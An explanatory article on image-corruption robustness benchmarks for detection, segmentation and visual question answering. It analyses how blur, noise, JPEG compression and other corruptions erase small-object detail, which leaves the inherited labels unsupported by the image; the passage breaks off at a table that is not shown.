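# Image corruptions that destroy task-relevant detail in detection, segmentation and visual question answering

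## Why a corrupted image can keep its class and lose its other labels

An image-corruption benchmark measures how much accuracy a computer-vision model loses on test photographs that researchers have deliberately degraded with blur, noise, heavy compression or simulated weather. Cameras in cars and phones often take poor pictures, and a model that does well on clean photographs may do badly on them. The correct answers usually come from the clean originals, so whatever an annotator marked on the sharp photograph also counts as correct for the blurred one.

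This shortcut works much better for some labels than for others. A street photograph 2,000 pixels wide might show a parked car filling much of the foreground, a more distant bus with a route number in digits ten pixels high, five bicycles close together in a rack, and a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 30 tall. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of six pixels spreads each point of light over a disc roughly 14 pixels across. The result is still recognizably a street, but the pedestrian has become a smudge that could be a post, the route number is unreadable, and the bicycles have merged into one dark band.

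### How researchers build a corrupted benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the recipe that later benchmarks follow. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the object each one shows, and ran every image through 15 corruption algorithms in four groups:

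- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise);
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom);
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness);
- digital effects (contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression).

The test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 main corruptions to each photograph at five severities, or strength settings, which gives 75 corrupted versions. Models should be trained without these corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra ones for tuning, so that the main 15 are used only in the final test.

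In their notation, x is an image, y its label, c a corruption and f the classifier. Corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over the corruptions. The corruption changes only x, and y is an inherited label, meaning an annotation made on the clean image and copied unchanged to the corrupted one. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, the download page for a Python version of the code, likewise documents a function that takes an image, the name of a corruption and a severity, but no label. It therefore applies the same procedure to a picture of a frog and a picture of a crowded junction.

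The argument for giving a corrupted image its original label is that people can still recognise the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich start by observing that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people much, which is reasonable for a single object that fills much of the frame. Its outline, colour and surroundings all indicate the same category, so the category stays clear unless a corruption removes most of them. Even so, they describe their severities as running from "negligible to pulverizing", and they note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change of brightness does. To put hard and easy corruptions on a common scale, they divided a model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption. This cannot show whether a corruption is hard because networks are weak or because the object is no longer visible.

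A corruption's severity number also does not show which labels an image will keep. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each corruption changes photographs at each severity setting. One of their measures was peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the corrupted image is closer to the original. At severity 3, JPEG compression scored 26.7 decibels and Gaussian noise 15.8, so corruptions with the same severity number can distort an image by very different amounts. The researchers add that such measures describe the size of a distortion, not its relevance to a task.

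In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) extended this approach from classification to object detection. They adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them to the detection datasets PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday scenes, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from 50 cities. They called the corrupted versions PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. Their main metric, mean performance under corruption (mPC), is a model's average score over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by the model's score on clean images.

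More recent work applies the same method to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes MMRobust-Bench, which applies 14 corruptions across seven existing test sets. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents Bench-C and uses it to test 13 models on multiple-choice questions under 19 corruption types at five severities.

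### Boxes, masks and answers

Classification assigns one label to a whole image, while the tasks in these later benchmarks assign many labels, most of which concern only a small part of the image.

An object detector draws a box around each object, names its class and gives the box a confidence score. Evaluators measure how well a predicted box fits a true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The evaluator checks the predicted boxes in order, starting with the most confident. A box is correct if its IoU with a true object of the same class reaches a set threshold and no earlier box has been matched to that object. Otherwise it is a false alarm. After each box, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found.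 Average precision (AP) is the average of precision over the range of recall, so both false alarms and missed objects lower it. PASCAL VOC uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO and Cityscapes average AP over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so tighter boxes score higher. COCO also reports AP separately by object size. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists its "small" category as areas below 32², or 1,024, pixels, which includes the distant walker's box at 360 pixels.

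Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car, person or sky, to every pixel. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* page defines the score for a class as IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN). Across the entire test set, TP counts the pixels the model correctly assigned to the class, FP the pixels it wrongly assigned to the class, and FN the pixels of the class it missed. Mean IoU is the average over classes. The score excludes pixels that annotators marked "void".

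IoU counts pixels, so large objects dominate it. Suppose the street photograph also contains a person near the camera who covers 20,000 pixels, while the distant walker covers 200. A model that segments the near person perfectly but misses the walker has an IoU of 20,000 / 20,200, or 0.99, for the class "person". A detector that finds only the near person gets an AP of about 0.5 for that class on this photograph. Cityscapes addresses this bias with a second score, which weights each object's pixels by the class's average object size divided by that object's size. If the average came from these two people alone, the weighted score would also be 0.5. A blur that erases every distant pedestrian in a test set can therefore cut AP sharply while leaving mean IoU almost unchanged.

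In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question in ordinary language and replies with a word or a short phrase rather than a box or mask. *VQA* (2015), which introduced the large dataset of that name, notes that the questions pick out different areas of an image, including background details, so a question may depend on a few hundred pixels. Ten people answer each question, and a model's answer scores the number of people who gave it divided by three, up to a maximum of one. The official tool averages this score over every set of nine annotators. According to *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018), an answer scores 100 per cent if four or more people gave it, 90 if three did, 60 if two did and 30 if one did. Before comparing answers, the tool converts capitals to lower case, turns number words into digits and removes articles, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*.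 If eight of the ten people counted five bicycles in the sharp photograph and two counted four, a model shown the blurred copy scores 100 per cent for "five", 60 per cent for "four" and zero if it declines to count.

Exact matching of this kind also introduces errors unrelated to image quality. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a judge that compared meanings to recheck answers that official scorers had marked wrong. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, the judge accepted 21 to 32 per cent of them. These shares are estimates, because the judge was given only text and not the image, but some of the errors counted on any corrupted VQA benchmark will be differences of wording.

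### What becomes of an inherited label

Many inherited labels are still valid, meaning that a careful observer could establish them from the corrupted image alone. In the blurred street photograph, the car's class, most of the road's mask and the answer to "Is there a bus?" are still valid. Validity can depend on how much detail a label requires. An observer may be sure that the car is there but unsure by several pixels where its bumper ends, which matters little at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a good deal at 0.95. Similarly, an observer might be able to tell that there are bicycles in an image too blurred to count them.

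Other labels, including the walker's box, the route number and the count of five, can no longer be recovered because the blur has averaged away the differences between neighbouring pixels that carried them. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), a study of how VLMs behave when they are uncertain, deliberately used a Gaussian blur of radius 30 to remove fine-grained evidence while preserving the overall structure of the image. The question about the bicycles cannot be answered from the blurred image, but the benchmark still has a gold answer, the answer it counts as correct. A model can match that answer by luck, since small numbers are common answers to "How many?", and it will then get full credit for something the picture does not show.

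A corruption that moves an object's edges can also leave its label in the wrong place. The elastic transformation in ImageNet-C stretches and contracts small regions of the image. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) classes it as a geometric corruption, alongside rotation and shear, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich grouped it with JPEG compression as a digital effect. The grouping matters a lot for detection but hardly at all for classification, since a stretched object keeps its class. Becker and colleagues point out that corrupted detection benchmarks do not warp the annotations along with the image, so the measured loss mixes visual damage with a mismatch between the image and its boxes.

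The same small shift lowers a small object's score more than a large object's. Suppose the transformation moves both the walker and the parked car five pixels to the right, and a detector draws a perfect box around each in its new position. The car's box measures 200 by 100 pixels, so its overlap with the inherited box is 195 × 100 pixels and the IoU is 0.951, which passes all ten thresholds. The walker's box measures 12 by 30 pixels, so the overlap is 7 × 30 pixels out of a combined 510 and the IoU is 0.41, which passes none. The evaluator therefore records one missed object and one false alarm, even though the detector located the walker exactly.

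A higher severity does not always mean a larger shift. Becker and colleagues measured that elastic transformation changed photographs more at severity 2 (12.8 decibels) than at severity 3 (18.7 decibels), where a lower value means a larger difference from the original.

Displacement can be corrected automatically by moving the annotations with the pixels, and libraries for training data already do this. *AlbumentationsX* (Iglovikov, 2026) describes a library that draws its random values once and applies them to the image, its masks and its boxes together. Moving the annotations cannot restore the lost route number, however. Iglovikov leaves the user to decide whether an operation preserves the correct label for the task, and software that processes only coordinates could hardly make that decision.

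### True of the scene, or supported by the image

If blur hides a pedestrian in a photograph, the label "there is a pedestrian here" is still true of the scene, but the image no longer supports it. Someone who knows more about the scene than the test image shows can therefore give a correct label that the image doesn't support. The maker of a corrupted benchmark is always in this position, because they have the clean original. A region is invalid if nobody can make out its content from the image, and it stays invalid even when other evidence reveals what it contains.

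A benchmark's labels should suit the purpose of its results. A carmaker measuring how often a camera system misses people in fog needs labels that are true of the scene, because a missed pedestrian is in the same danger whether the fog or the software caused the miss. Someone comparing two models, or trying to improve one, needs labels that the image supports. If they use scene labels without checking them, they may blame a model for failing on images where no observer could do better than guess from context. They would then be counting information loss as model fragility, which is failure on an image that still contains what the model needs.

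The risk grows with the share of small objects. Michaelis and colleagues found that one detector kept about 60 per cent of its clean score on PASCAL-C and 33 per cent on Cityscapes-C, and they noted that Cityscapes contains many small objects. The average score alone does not show how many of those objects were still visible after corruption. Bench-C may have a similar problem. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* kept the questions on which models' predictions were sensitive to corruption. This makes the test sharper, but predictions are also likely to be sensitive when corruption has removed the evidence needed to answer the question.

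A test can also wrongly excuse a model by treating evidence as missing when it is present. In their opening example, Michaelis and colleagues show a standard detector that misses objects once snow is added, although the objects are "still clearly visible to a human eye". Those objects should stay in the test, but a rule that treats a model's own failure as proof of lost evidence would remove them. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses this type of rule to build examples for its study of VLM errors. It applies a combination of blur, noise, compression and downscaling in increasing steps, asks the model at each step whether it still recognises the named entity, and labels the first image on which the model fails as a "visual-evidence failure". This is a sound way to find the point at which a particular model stops recognising the entity. It would be circular as a test of what the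 image contains, because the evidence would count as lost at a milder level of corruption for a weaker model.

The standard therefore has to come from outside the model under test, and human observers are the obvious source. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) formally requires a vision system to keep giving the same answers within the range of visual change that people tolerate. It established these ranges through experiments in which 2,000 participants had to recognise cars under eight transformations, including frost, defocus blur and JPEG compression. The ranges apply to recognising a car, and a person who can still do that through heavy frost may be unable to read the number plate even through much lighter frost.

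## Estimating which details a corruption removes

A benchmark maker can reduce the number of labels that people need to check by first calculating the smallest detail that each corruption preserves. The calculation uses the corruption's settings and the detail's size and contrast in the clean image. Having people check every label would show which ones can still be determined from the corrupted images, but 15 corruptions at five severities turn COCO's 5,000 validation images into 375,000 corrupted copies.

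YAMLE, a software library, publishes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C functions that includes the settings for every severity. COCO-C and Cityscapes-C come from a separate package, imagecorruptions, which PyPI describes as an extension of the same functions. The settings should therefore apply to these datasets too, and a measurement of noise on COCO, described below, suggests that they do.

### Blur and downscaling

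Stripes are a convenient way to describe fine detail. The period p of a striped pattern is the width in pixels of one light stripe plus one dark one. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and its width σ is the standard deviation of those weights in pixels. The stripes stay where they were, but light and dark mix, which multiplies their contrast by

exp(−2π²σ²/p²).

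Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the contrast of stripes with a period of p pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/p²). For a period of 8 pixels, this factor is 0.29 at σ = 2 and 0.007 at σ = 4. It falls steeply because doubling σ quadruples the exponent. The factor depends only on the ratio of p to σ, and it reaches a tenth when p is about 2.9σ. The five severities of Gaussian blur use σ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so they reduce contrast to a tenth at periods of roughly 3, 6, 9, 12 and 18 pixels.

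The blurred street photograph had σ = 6. If the five bicycles stood 12 pixels apart, their pattern kept 0.7 per cent of its contrast, so they appear as a single dark band. The distant pedestrian, 12 pixels wide, resembles one stripe of a pattern with a period of 24 pixels, which keeps 29 per cent of its contrast, enough to leave a smudge. A leg 4 pixels wide corresponds to a period of 8 pixels and keeps practically none. These are estimates, since a real object mixes many periods.

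Gaussian blur is one of the four extra corruptions for tuning. The main 15 include defocus blur, which averages over a disc with a radius of 3 pixels at severity 1 and 10 at severity 5. As stripes get finer, their contrast first reaches zero at a period of 1.64 times the radius, or about 16 pixels at severity 5. Some finer stripes reappear faintly with light and dark swapped, so an observer may see stripes in the wrong places. Motion blur acts along one direction, so stripes parallel to the movement keep their contrast however long the smear is.

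Downscaling by a factor r makes each new pixel cover r old ones in each direction. A light stripe and a dark stripe need at least one new pixel each, so downscaling removes stripe patterns with periods shorter than 2r pixels. Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again. At severity 5 it shrinks the width to a quarter, so r = 4 and the limit is 8 pixels. A pattern with a period of exactly 8 pixels is preserved if each 4-pixel stripe fills one new pixel, but shifting it by two pixels makes every new pixel half light and half dark, and the result is plain grey.

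A pattern finer than the limit can also produce a false, coarser one. Stripes with a period of 5 pixels, shrunk by a factor of 4, can become stripes with a period of 20 pixels, measured in the original image, and about a quarter of the contrast. Someone counting the bars of a railing in that image could get a clear count that is a quarter of the true number.

### Noise

Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel. An observer can average some of it away, because the mean of n pixels fluctuates √n times less than a single pixel does. The detectability of an object is therefore

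contrast × √n / σ,

where n is the number of pixels it covers, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and contrast is the difference in brightness between object and background, with black at 0 and white at 1.

In YAMLE's copy of the code, severity 5 is σ = 0.38 for any image larger than 64 pixels. At a contrast of 0.1, a 10 × 10 object scores 2.6 and a 4 × 4 object scores 1.05. The distant walker, who covers 200 pixels, scores 3.7.

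An ideal observer who knows exactly what the object looks like, and must choose which of two places contains it, is right 97 per cent of the time at a score of 2.6 and 77 per cent of the time at 1.05. Searching a whole photograph is much harder. An image of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels holds 20,000 separate 10 × 10 patches, and noise alone would make about 85 of them look at least as bright as an object with a score of 2.6. The Rose criterion, an old rule of thumb in imaging, requires a score of about 5, which noise would reach in roughly one patch in three million.

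The code draws separate noise for the red, green and blue channels, so a grey object on a grey background gives three independent readings per pixel. This multiplies the scores above by √3, to 4.6 and 1.8. The code also clips every result to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the formula approximate. Around mid-grey, clipping affects about a fifth of the values but hardly changes the score, because it reduces contrast and noise by similar amounts. For a 10 × 10 object of brightness 0.2 on a background of 0.1, clipping lowers the single-channel score from 2.6 to about 2.4.

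Clipping also raises the peak signal-to-noise ratios that Becker and colleagues measured on COCO. Without clipping, σ = 0.38 would give 8.4 decibels, but they measured 10.6. At severity 1, where σ = 0.08 and clipping is rarer, the same calculation gives 21.9 decibels, and they measured 22.3. This close match is good evidence that the corrupted COCO images use the same noise settings.

Impulse noise needs a different calculation because it leaves some values unchanged. At severity 5, it turns 27 per cent of the values black or white, so a 4 × 4 object keeps about 12 of its 16 values in each channel. A filter that discards extreme values could recover much of the object. A detector that misses it may well be fragile, even though the picture looks terrible.

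### JPEG compression

A JPEG encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It converts the brightness of each block into 64 coefficients, each the amount of one striped or chequered pattern in the block. It divides every coefficient by a quantisation step and rounds to the nearest whole number. Any coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero, and the decoder cannot restore it. The steps grow as the quality setting falls, and they are generally larger for finer patterns.

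ImageNet-C's JPEG corruption uses quality 25 at severity 1 and quality 7 at severity 5. JPEG rounds each frequency coefficient in an 8×8 pixel block to the nearest multiple of a quantization step. Vertical stripes whose light and dark parts differ by 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, or about 25 of 255 gray levels, have a coefficient of about 72 if they line up with the block, whether their period is 8 pixels or 4. At quality 7, the usual brightness table sets the quantization step to 71 for the 8-pixel period, so the coefficient rounds to 71 and the stripes survive. For the 4-pixel period the step is 171, so the coefficient is less than half a step and rounds to zero, which removes the stripes. At quality 25 the step for the 4-pixel period is only 48, so those stripes remain.

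Black and white stripes would have a coefficient ten times as large and would survive at either quality. Whether JPEG removes a detail therefore depends on its contrast as well as its size. A pale coat against a pale wall can vanish while a bold road marking of the same width stays. Colour detail usually disappears sooner, because encoders normally store colour at half the resolution and with coarser steps. A small red lamp may turn grey before its outline disappears.

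### Unreadable to people, still in the file

A corruption can make detail invisible to a person without removing it from the image. At severity 5, for example, the contrast corruption multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by 0.05, which squeezes the photograph into about 13 brightness levels and makes it look almost uniformly grey. Multiplying the differences by 20 restores much of the scene. However, differences of less than about 20 levels in the original shrink to less than one level and may be permanently lost in rounding.

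Gaussian blur alone is nearly reversible. It multiplies the contrast at each period by a known factor that never quite reaches zero, so software could divide by the factors and recover the original if the blurred values were exact. But an ordinary image file rounds them to 256 levels. Stripes with a period of 8 pixels and an initial contrast of 25 levels keep about 7 levels at σ = 2, which software can amplify. At σ = 4 they keep less than a fifth of a level, which rounding will usually erase. Restoring any surviving trace would mean multiplying it by 139, along with every rounding error at that period.

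Noise added after blur makes detail unrecoverable at much smaller blur widths. In a real camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, and any attempt to reverse the blur amplifies that noise. The benchmarks blur a finished photograph and add no noise afterwards. Synthetic blur may therefore destroy less information than real defocus of the same width, although the two look equally unreadable.

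In a label audit, a label is invalid if people cannot read the detail it describes. A model that still gets the detail right may be using differences too faint for people to see, rather than guessing. To claim that the corruption has removed the evidence, a benchmark maker has to compare what is left of the detail with the rounding and noise in the image.

A model can also stop using evidence before it disappears. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four VLMs 2,765 questions, each with a text passage and an image that supported different answers, and progressively blurred the images. On scanned documents, σ = 2 was enough to shift one model, Qwen3.5-4B, from the image's answer to the passage's. The shift was more gradual on the two photographic datasets. Barua and colleagues think the likely reason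 is that document questions depend on fine details, which even mild blur removes. The formula fits that explanation if the print was small, since σ = 2 leaves under 1 per cent of the contrast at a period of 4 pixels but 29 per cent at 8 pixels. But the experiment measured which answer the models preferred, not whether the text was legible, and a person might still have been able to read the larger print.

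### One severity setting on different images

*A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2025) treats a corrupted image as the result of the corruption type, the severity and the clean image. A severity number does not account for the clean image, including the size of its objects in pixels.

The ImageNet-C code reduces its Gaussian blur only for very small images. At severity 5, σ is 1 pixel for images 32 pixels wide, 1.5 for images 64 pixels wide, and 6 for everything larger. A 224-pixel ImageNet picture and a 2,048-pixel Cityscapes frame therefore get the same blur, although σ is 2.7 per cent of the width of the first and 0.3 per cent of the second. This blur degrades a car that fills the frame far less in the larger image, but it degrades a pedestrian 12 pixels wide equally in both.

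Many models shrink their input, so the effect of a corruption also depends on whether it is applied before or after shrinking. If a researcher halves the width and height of the street photograph and then blurs it with σ = 6, the walker is 6 pixels wide and keeps 0.7 per cent of his contrast, compared with 29 per cent if the blur comes first. If the researcher adds noise before halving the image, the halving averages the noise over groups of four pixels, and the 10 × 10 object still scores 2.6. If the researcher adds the noise afterwards, the object covers only 5 × 5 pixels and scores 1.3. A benchmark should therefore report the image size at which it applied each corruption.

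Zoom blur removes more detail from objects farther from the centre of the image. At severity 5, the code averages copies of the image enlarged by up to 30 per cent, so a point near the centre hardly moves, while a point 1,000 pixels away spreads over 300 pixels. A pedestrian near the centre can therefore remain recognisable when an identical one near the edge does not.

One remedy is to scale severity to the objects in the task. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, sets the length of its camera-motion blur to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25 times the spacing between heads. At the strongest setting, heads 40 pixels apart are blurred over 10 pixels, and heads 12 pixels apart over 3. The same severity is then about as likely to disrupt the count in both images. A detection benchmark could similarly scale blur to box width, but no single blur length is proportionate to both a bus and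 a distant pedestrian in the same photograph.

Severity numbers from different benchmarks are even less comparable. *DistortBench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can identify distortions, takes most of its settings from a dataset in which they were adjusted so that visual quality falls in roughly even steps. Its level 3 blur has σ = 1, while ImageNet-C's has σ = 3. Stripes with a period of 8 pixels keep 73 per cent of their contrast at σ = 1 and 6 per cent at σ = 3. For JPEG compression, *DistortBench* is milder than ImageNet-C at level 3 (quality 24 against 15) but harsher at level 4 (7 against 10).

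*SwordBench* (2026), which evaluates ways of steering a model's internal representation of images, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the highest level, because it often hides the target object. This is a reasonable precaution when each image has one main object. For street scenes, it would discard images in which many cars are still clearly visible and keep images in which small details were already lost at severity 2.

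### What image-quality scores miss

General image-quality measures compare the clean and corrupted images directly, but two of them correlated only weakly with detector performance when Michaelis and colleagues tested them on PASCAL-C in 2019. They measured performance by rPC, the share of its clean score that a detector keeps. Root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of the change in pixel values, had a correlation of 0.45 with rPC. This is the wrong direction, because it means the detector tended to do better under corruptions that changed the pixels more. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns as well as brightness, had a correlation of 0.48, which is in the right direction. Neither correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level, which would require a value above about 0.51 with 15 corruptions as the data points.

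They explained the RMSE result by saying that fog and brightness change the whole image but preserve local structure, whereas impulse noise alters few pixels but greatly harms detection. This is broadly right, but brightness can also destroy local structure at high severity. The corruption raises each pixel's brightness by up to 0.5 and clips the result at 1. At severity 5, every pixel that started above 0.5 reaches the maximum, so white lettering on a pale grey sign disappears.

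Measurements by Becker and colleagues show that ranking corruptions by pixel error can be misleading. Severity 5 brightness scored 9.4 decibels and severity 5 Gaussian blur 20.8, so the typical pixel error was almost four times larger for brightness. Yet the blur merges the bicycles, while the brightness change leaves them countable unless they are in a bright part of the scene. LPIPS, a measure based on the features of a neural network, reflects the loss of detail better. Its value is higher for that blur than for severity 5 fog (0.54 against 0.40).

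All these measures average over the whole image, so small objects barely affect them. Suppose someone paints out the distant walker, changing 200 of two million pixels by 0.3 each. The edited photograph has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 50 decibels, whereas the mildest JPEG setting, which leaves the walker in place, averaged 28 decibels on COCO.

A monitor built on a detector's own features has the same limit if it gives one score per image. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) trained such a monitor to measure how far an image departs from clean conditions, and state that they did not aim to predict whether individual detections are correct. Comparing the clean and corrupted pixels around each annotated object is more useful for auditing labels.

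### Surviving detail by corruption

The table applies the calculations to images larger than 64 pixels. The limit for Gaussian blur is the period at which a tenth of the contrast remains, and for defocus blur it is the period at which contrast first reaches zero. The Gaussian noise row assumes a contrast of 0.1, one colour channel and a score of 5, and the JPEG row assumes vertical stripes with a contrast of 0.1. Frost, snow and spatter have no row because they cover only parts of the image, and the effect of realistic fog also depends on distance.

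| Corruption | Setting, severity 1 to 5 | What survives at severity 1 | What survives at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | σ from 1 to 6 pixels | Periods above 3 pixels | Periods above 18 pixels |
| Defocus blur | Radius from 3 to 10 pixels | Periods above 5 pixels | Periods above 16 pixels |
| Pixelation | Width reduced to 0.6, down to 0.25 | Periods above 3.3 pixels | Periods above 8 pixels |
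| Gaussian noise | σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | Squares at least 4 pixels wide | Squares at least 19 pixels wide |
| Impulse noise | 3 to 27 per cent of values replaced | 97 per cent of values, unchanged | 73 per cent of values, unchanged |
| JPEG compression | Quality from 25 down to 7 | Stripes with a period of 4 pixels | Stripes with a period of 8 pixels, but not 4 |
| Reduced contrast | Differences multiplied by 0.4, down to 0.05 | Differences above about 3 levels | Differences above about 20 levels |
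| Brightness | 0.1 to 0.5 added | Detail darker than 0.9 | Detail darker than 0.5 |

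## Checking the boxes of small and occluded objects

Boxes inherited from the clean image are most likely to be wrong for small or partly hidden objects, because a corruption can easily erase these objects or shift them away from their boxes.

### The 2019 results

Michaelis and colleagues built PASCAL-C from the 2007 test set of PASCAL VOC, and COCO-C and Cityscapes-C from the validation sets of COCO and Cityscapes. They adapted the ImageNet-C functions to work on images of any size and on greyscale images, which make up 2 to 3 per cent of the photographs in PASCAL and COCO. They also replaced the external program used for motion blur and snow with their own Python code. They describe no change to the boxes and no check on whether people could still find the objects in the corrupted images.

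Researchers still work this way. In a 2026 study of detectors that monitor their own input, Becker and colleagues corrupted COCO with the same suite at five severities "with unchanged labels".

The 2019 scores below are for Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector that proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still cite the pattern across the three datasets.

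| Test set | Score used | Clean score | mPC | rPC | Shorter side of the image given to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-C | AP at IoU 0.5 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% | 600 pixels |
| COCO-C | AP averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% | 800 pixels |
| Cityscapes-C | AP averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% | 1,024 pixels |

Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes has many small objects. These may have caused the larger drop, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

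PASCAL's figure is not comparable with the other two because its metric is more lenient. Suppose a detector finds the same objects in clean and corrupted images, with no false alarms, but corruption makes its boxes looser and lowers their IoU from 0.85 to 0.70. At PASCAL's single threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps its whole score. COCO and Cityscapes use ten thresholds, and its boxes pass eight of them on clean images but five on corrupted ones, so it keeps 62.5 per cent of its score. Some of PASCAL's advantage could therefore come from the metric.

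The comparison between COCO and Cityscapes is fairer because both use the same metric and their clean scores are almost equal. A typical COCO photograph is 640 pixels wide and a Cityscapes frame is 2,048, so an object that fills a tenth of the frame's width should lose less detail to the same blur in Cityscapes. The score still fell further on Cityscapes, which is consistent with the small-object explanation.

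However, zoom blur is worse in wide images. At severity 5, it smears a point at the side of a Cityscapes frame over about 300 pixels, compared with 96 in a COCO photograph. The detectors also learned from very different amounts of data, about 118,000 photographs for COCO and 2,975 for Cityscapes. When Michaelis and colleagues added training images repainted in the style of artworks, rPC on Cityscapes-C rose to 47.4 per cent, so detail missing from the corrupted images cannot account for the whole drop. Small objects probably explain part of it, but the paper doesn't report scores by object size, so it is unclear how much.

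### How invisible objects limit average precision

Suppose that a share q of the boxes in a corrupted test set surround objects that nobody can find. A detector that does not guess can then reach a recall of at most 1 − q, and AP counts precision as zero at every higher level of recall. Therefore

AP ≤ 1 − q, approximately.

The limit is approximate because evaluation tools sample recall at fixed points. If q is 0.2, a perfect detector scores 81/101 (0.802) with COCO's 101 points and 9/11 (0.818) with the 11 points of the 2007 PASCAL challenge. Lucky guesses can also push a score above the limit.

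Evaluators calculate AP for each class and then average the scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If a test has only two classes, and a corruption hides 60 per cent of the traffic lights but none of the buses, the mean AP cannot exceed 0.7, however many traffic lights there are.

COCO classifies objects as small up to 32² pixels, medium up to 96² (9,216) pixels and large above that. According to COCO's evaluation guide, about 41 per cent of objects are small, 34 per cent medium and 24 per cent large. If a corruption hid half of the small objects, a tenth of the medium ones and none of the large ones, q would be 0.24 and the ceiling about 0.76, assuming every object class has the same mix of sizes.

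Those shares of hidden objects are invented for the example. Michaelis and colleagues did not measure q for COCO-C, though a later study may have.

Faster R-CNN averaged 0.18 on COCO-C, far below a ceiling of 0.76, but invisible objects can lower even a score that low. Suppose there are 100 objects of one class, 40 of them small, and two detectors that make no false alarms, so AP equals the share of objects found. On clean images, both detectors find the same 48 larger objects, but detector A finds 12 small ones and detector B finds 24. A corruption then hides every small object and leaves the rest easy to see.

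| | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.60 | 0.48 | 80% |
| Detector B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 67% |

Both detectors find the same objects in the corrupted images. B looks more fragile by rPC only because it was better at finding small objects before the corruption hid them.

A similar effect may have influenced the 2019 results for different backbones, the parts of detectors that extract features from images. Replacing Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 backbone with the largest ResNeXt raised its clean score by 5.0 points and its mPC by 5.2. Michaelis and colleagues found that gains on clean images carried over to every type of corruption except blur. Blur may have hidden the objects that only the stronger backbones could find, or it may confuse strong and weak backbones alike. A single score for all object sizes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

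### Scores by object size

Newer benchmarks test many more detectors but still focus on overall AP. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests 61 detectors, including recent transformer-based ones, at severity 3. It uses the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and eight others that account for scene depth. Detectors with higher AP on clean images also tended to have higher AP on corrupted ones, and transformer backbones generally did better than convolutional ones.

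The study also recorded AP for small, medium and large objects. These scores correlated strongly with overall AP on clean images, in fog and in low light, so the study used overall AP alone for its main analysis. That is reasonable for ranking detectors, but the correlations do not show that small and large objects lose the same share of their score. If fog cut every detector's AP by 90 per cent for small objects and by 30 per cent overall, the two scores would still correlate across detectors.

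Its main robustness score is a detector's AP under whichever corruption harms it most. This score was very low for every detector because they all failed almost completely under a few of the depth-based corruptions, including two motion blurs and fog. The study keeps these corruptions because it considers them realistic. But when 61 detectors fail on the same images, the detectors may share a weakness or the images may no longer show the objects. Using the worst corruption makes the score depend on the images where these two explanations are hardest to tell apart.

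In their 2026 taxonomy of degradations, Becker and colleagues tested four detectors released from 2023 onwards on COCO, again measuring mainly overall AP. At the same severity number, ImageNet-C corruptions generally lowered AP more than distortions designed for research on perceived image quality. They explain that benchmark corruptions are designed to disrupt the cues for recognising objects, while the other distortions may preserve each object's structure. Under that explanation, AP could fall because the detectors are fragile or because the images no longer contain the evidence needed to detect the objects.

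### Boxes that no longer fit

If a square object with sides of s pixels moves d pixels sideways and d pixels up or down, a perfect box around its new position overlaps the inherited box by

IoU = (s − d)² / (2s² − (s − d)²).

If a 12 × 12 pixel box is shifted by 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically, it overlaps the original box by 10 × 10 = 100 pixels. The two boxes together cover 188 pixels, so the IoU is 0.53. The same shift gives a 100 × 100 pixel box an IoU of 0.92. The table gives the IoU for three box sizes, with the number of COCO's ten thresholds passed in brackets.

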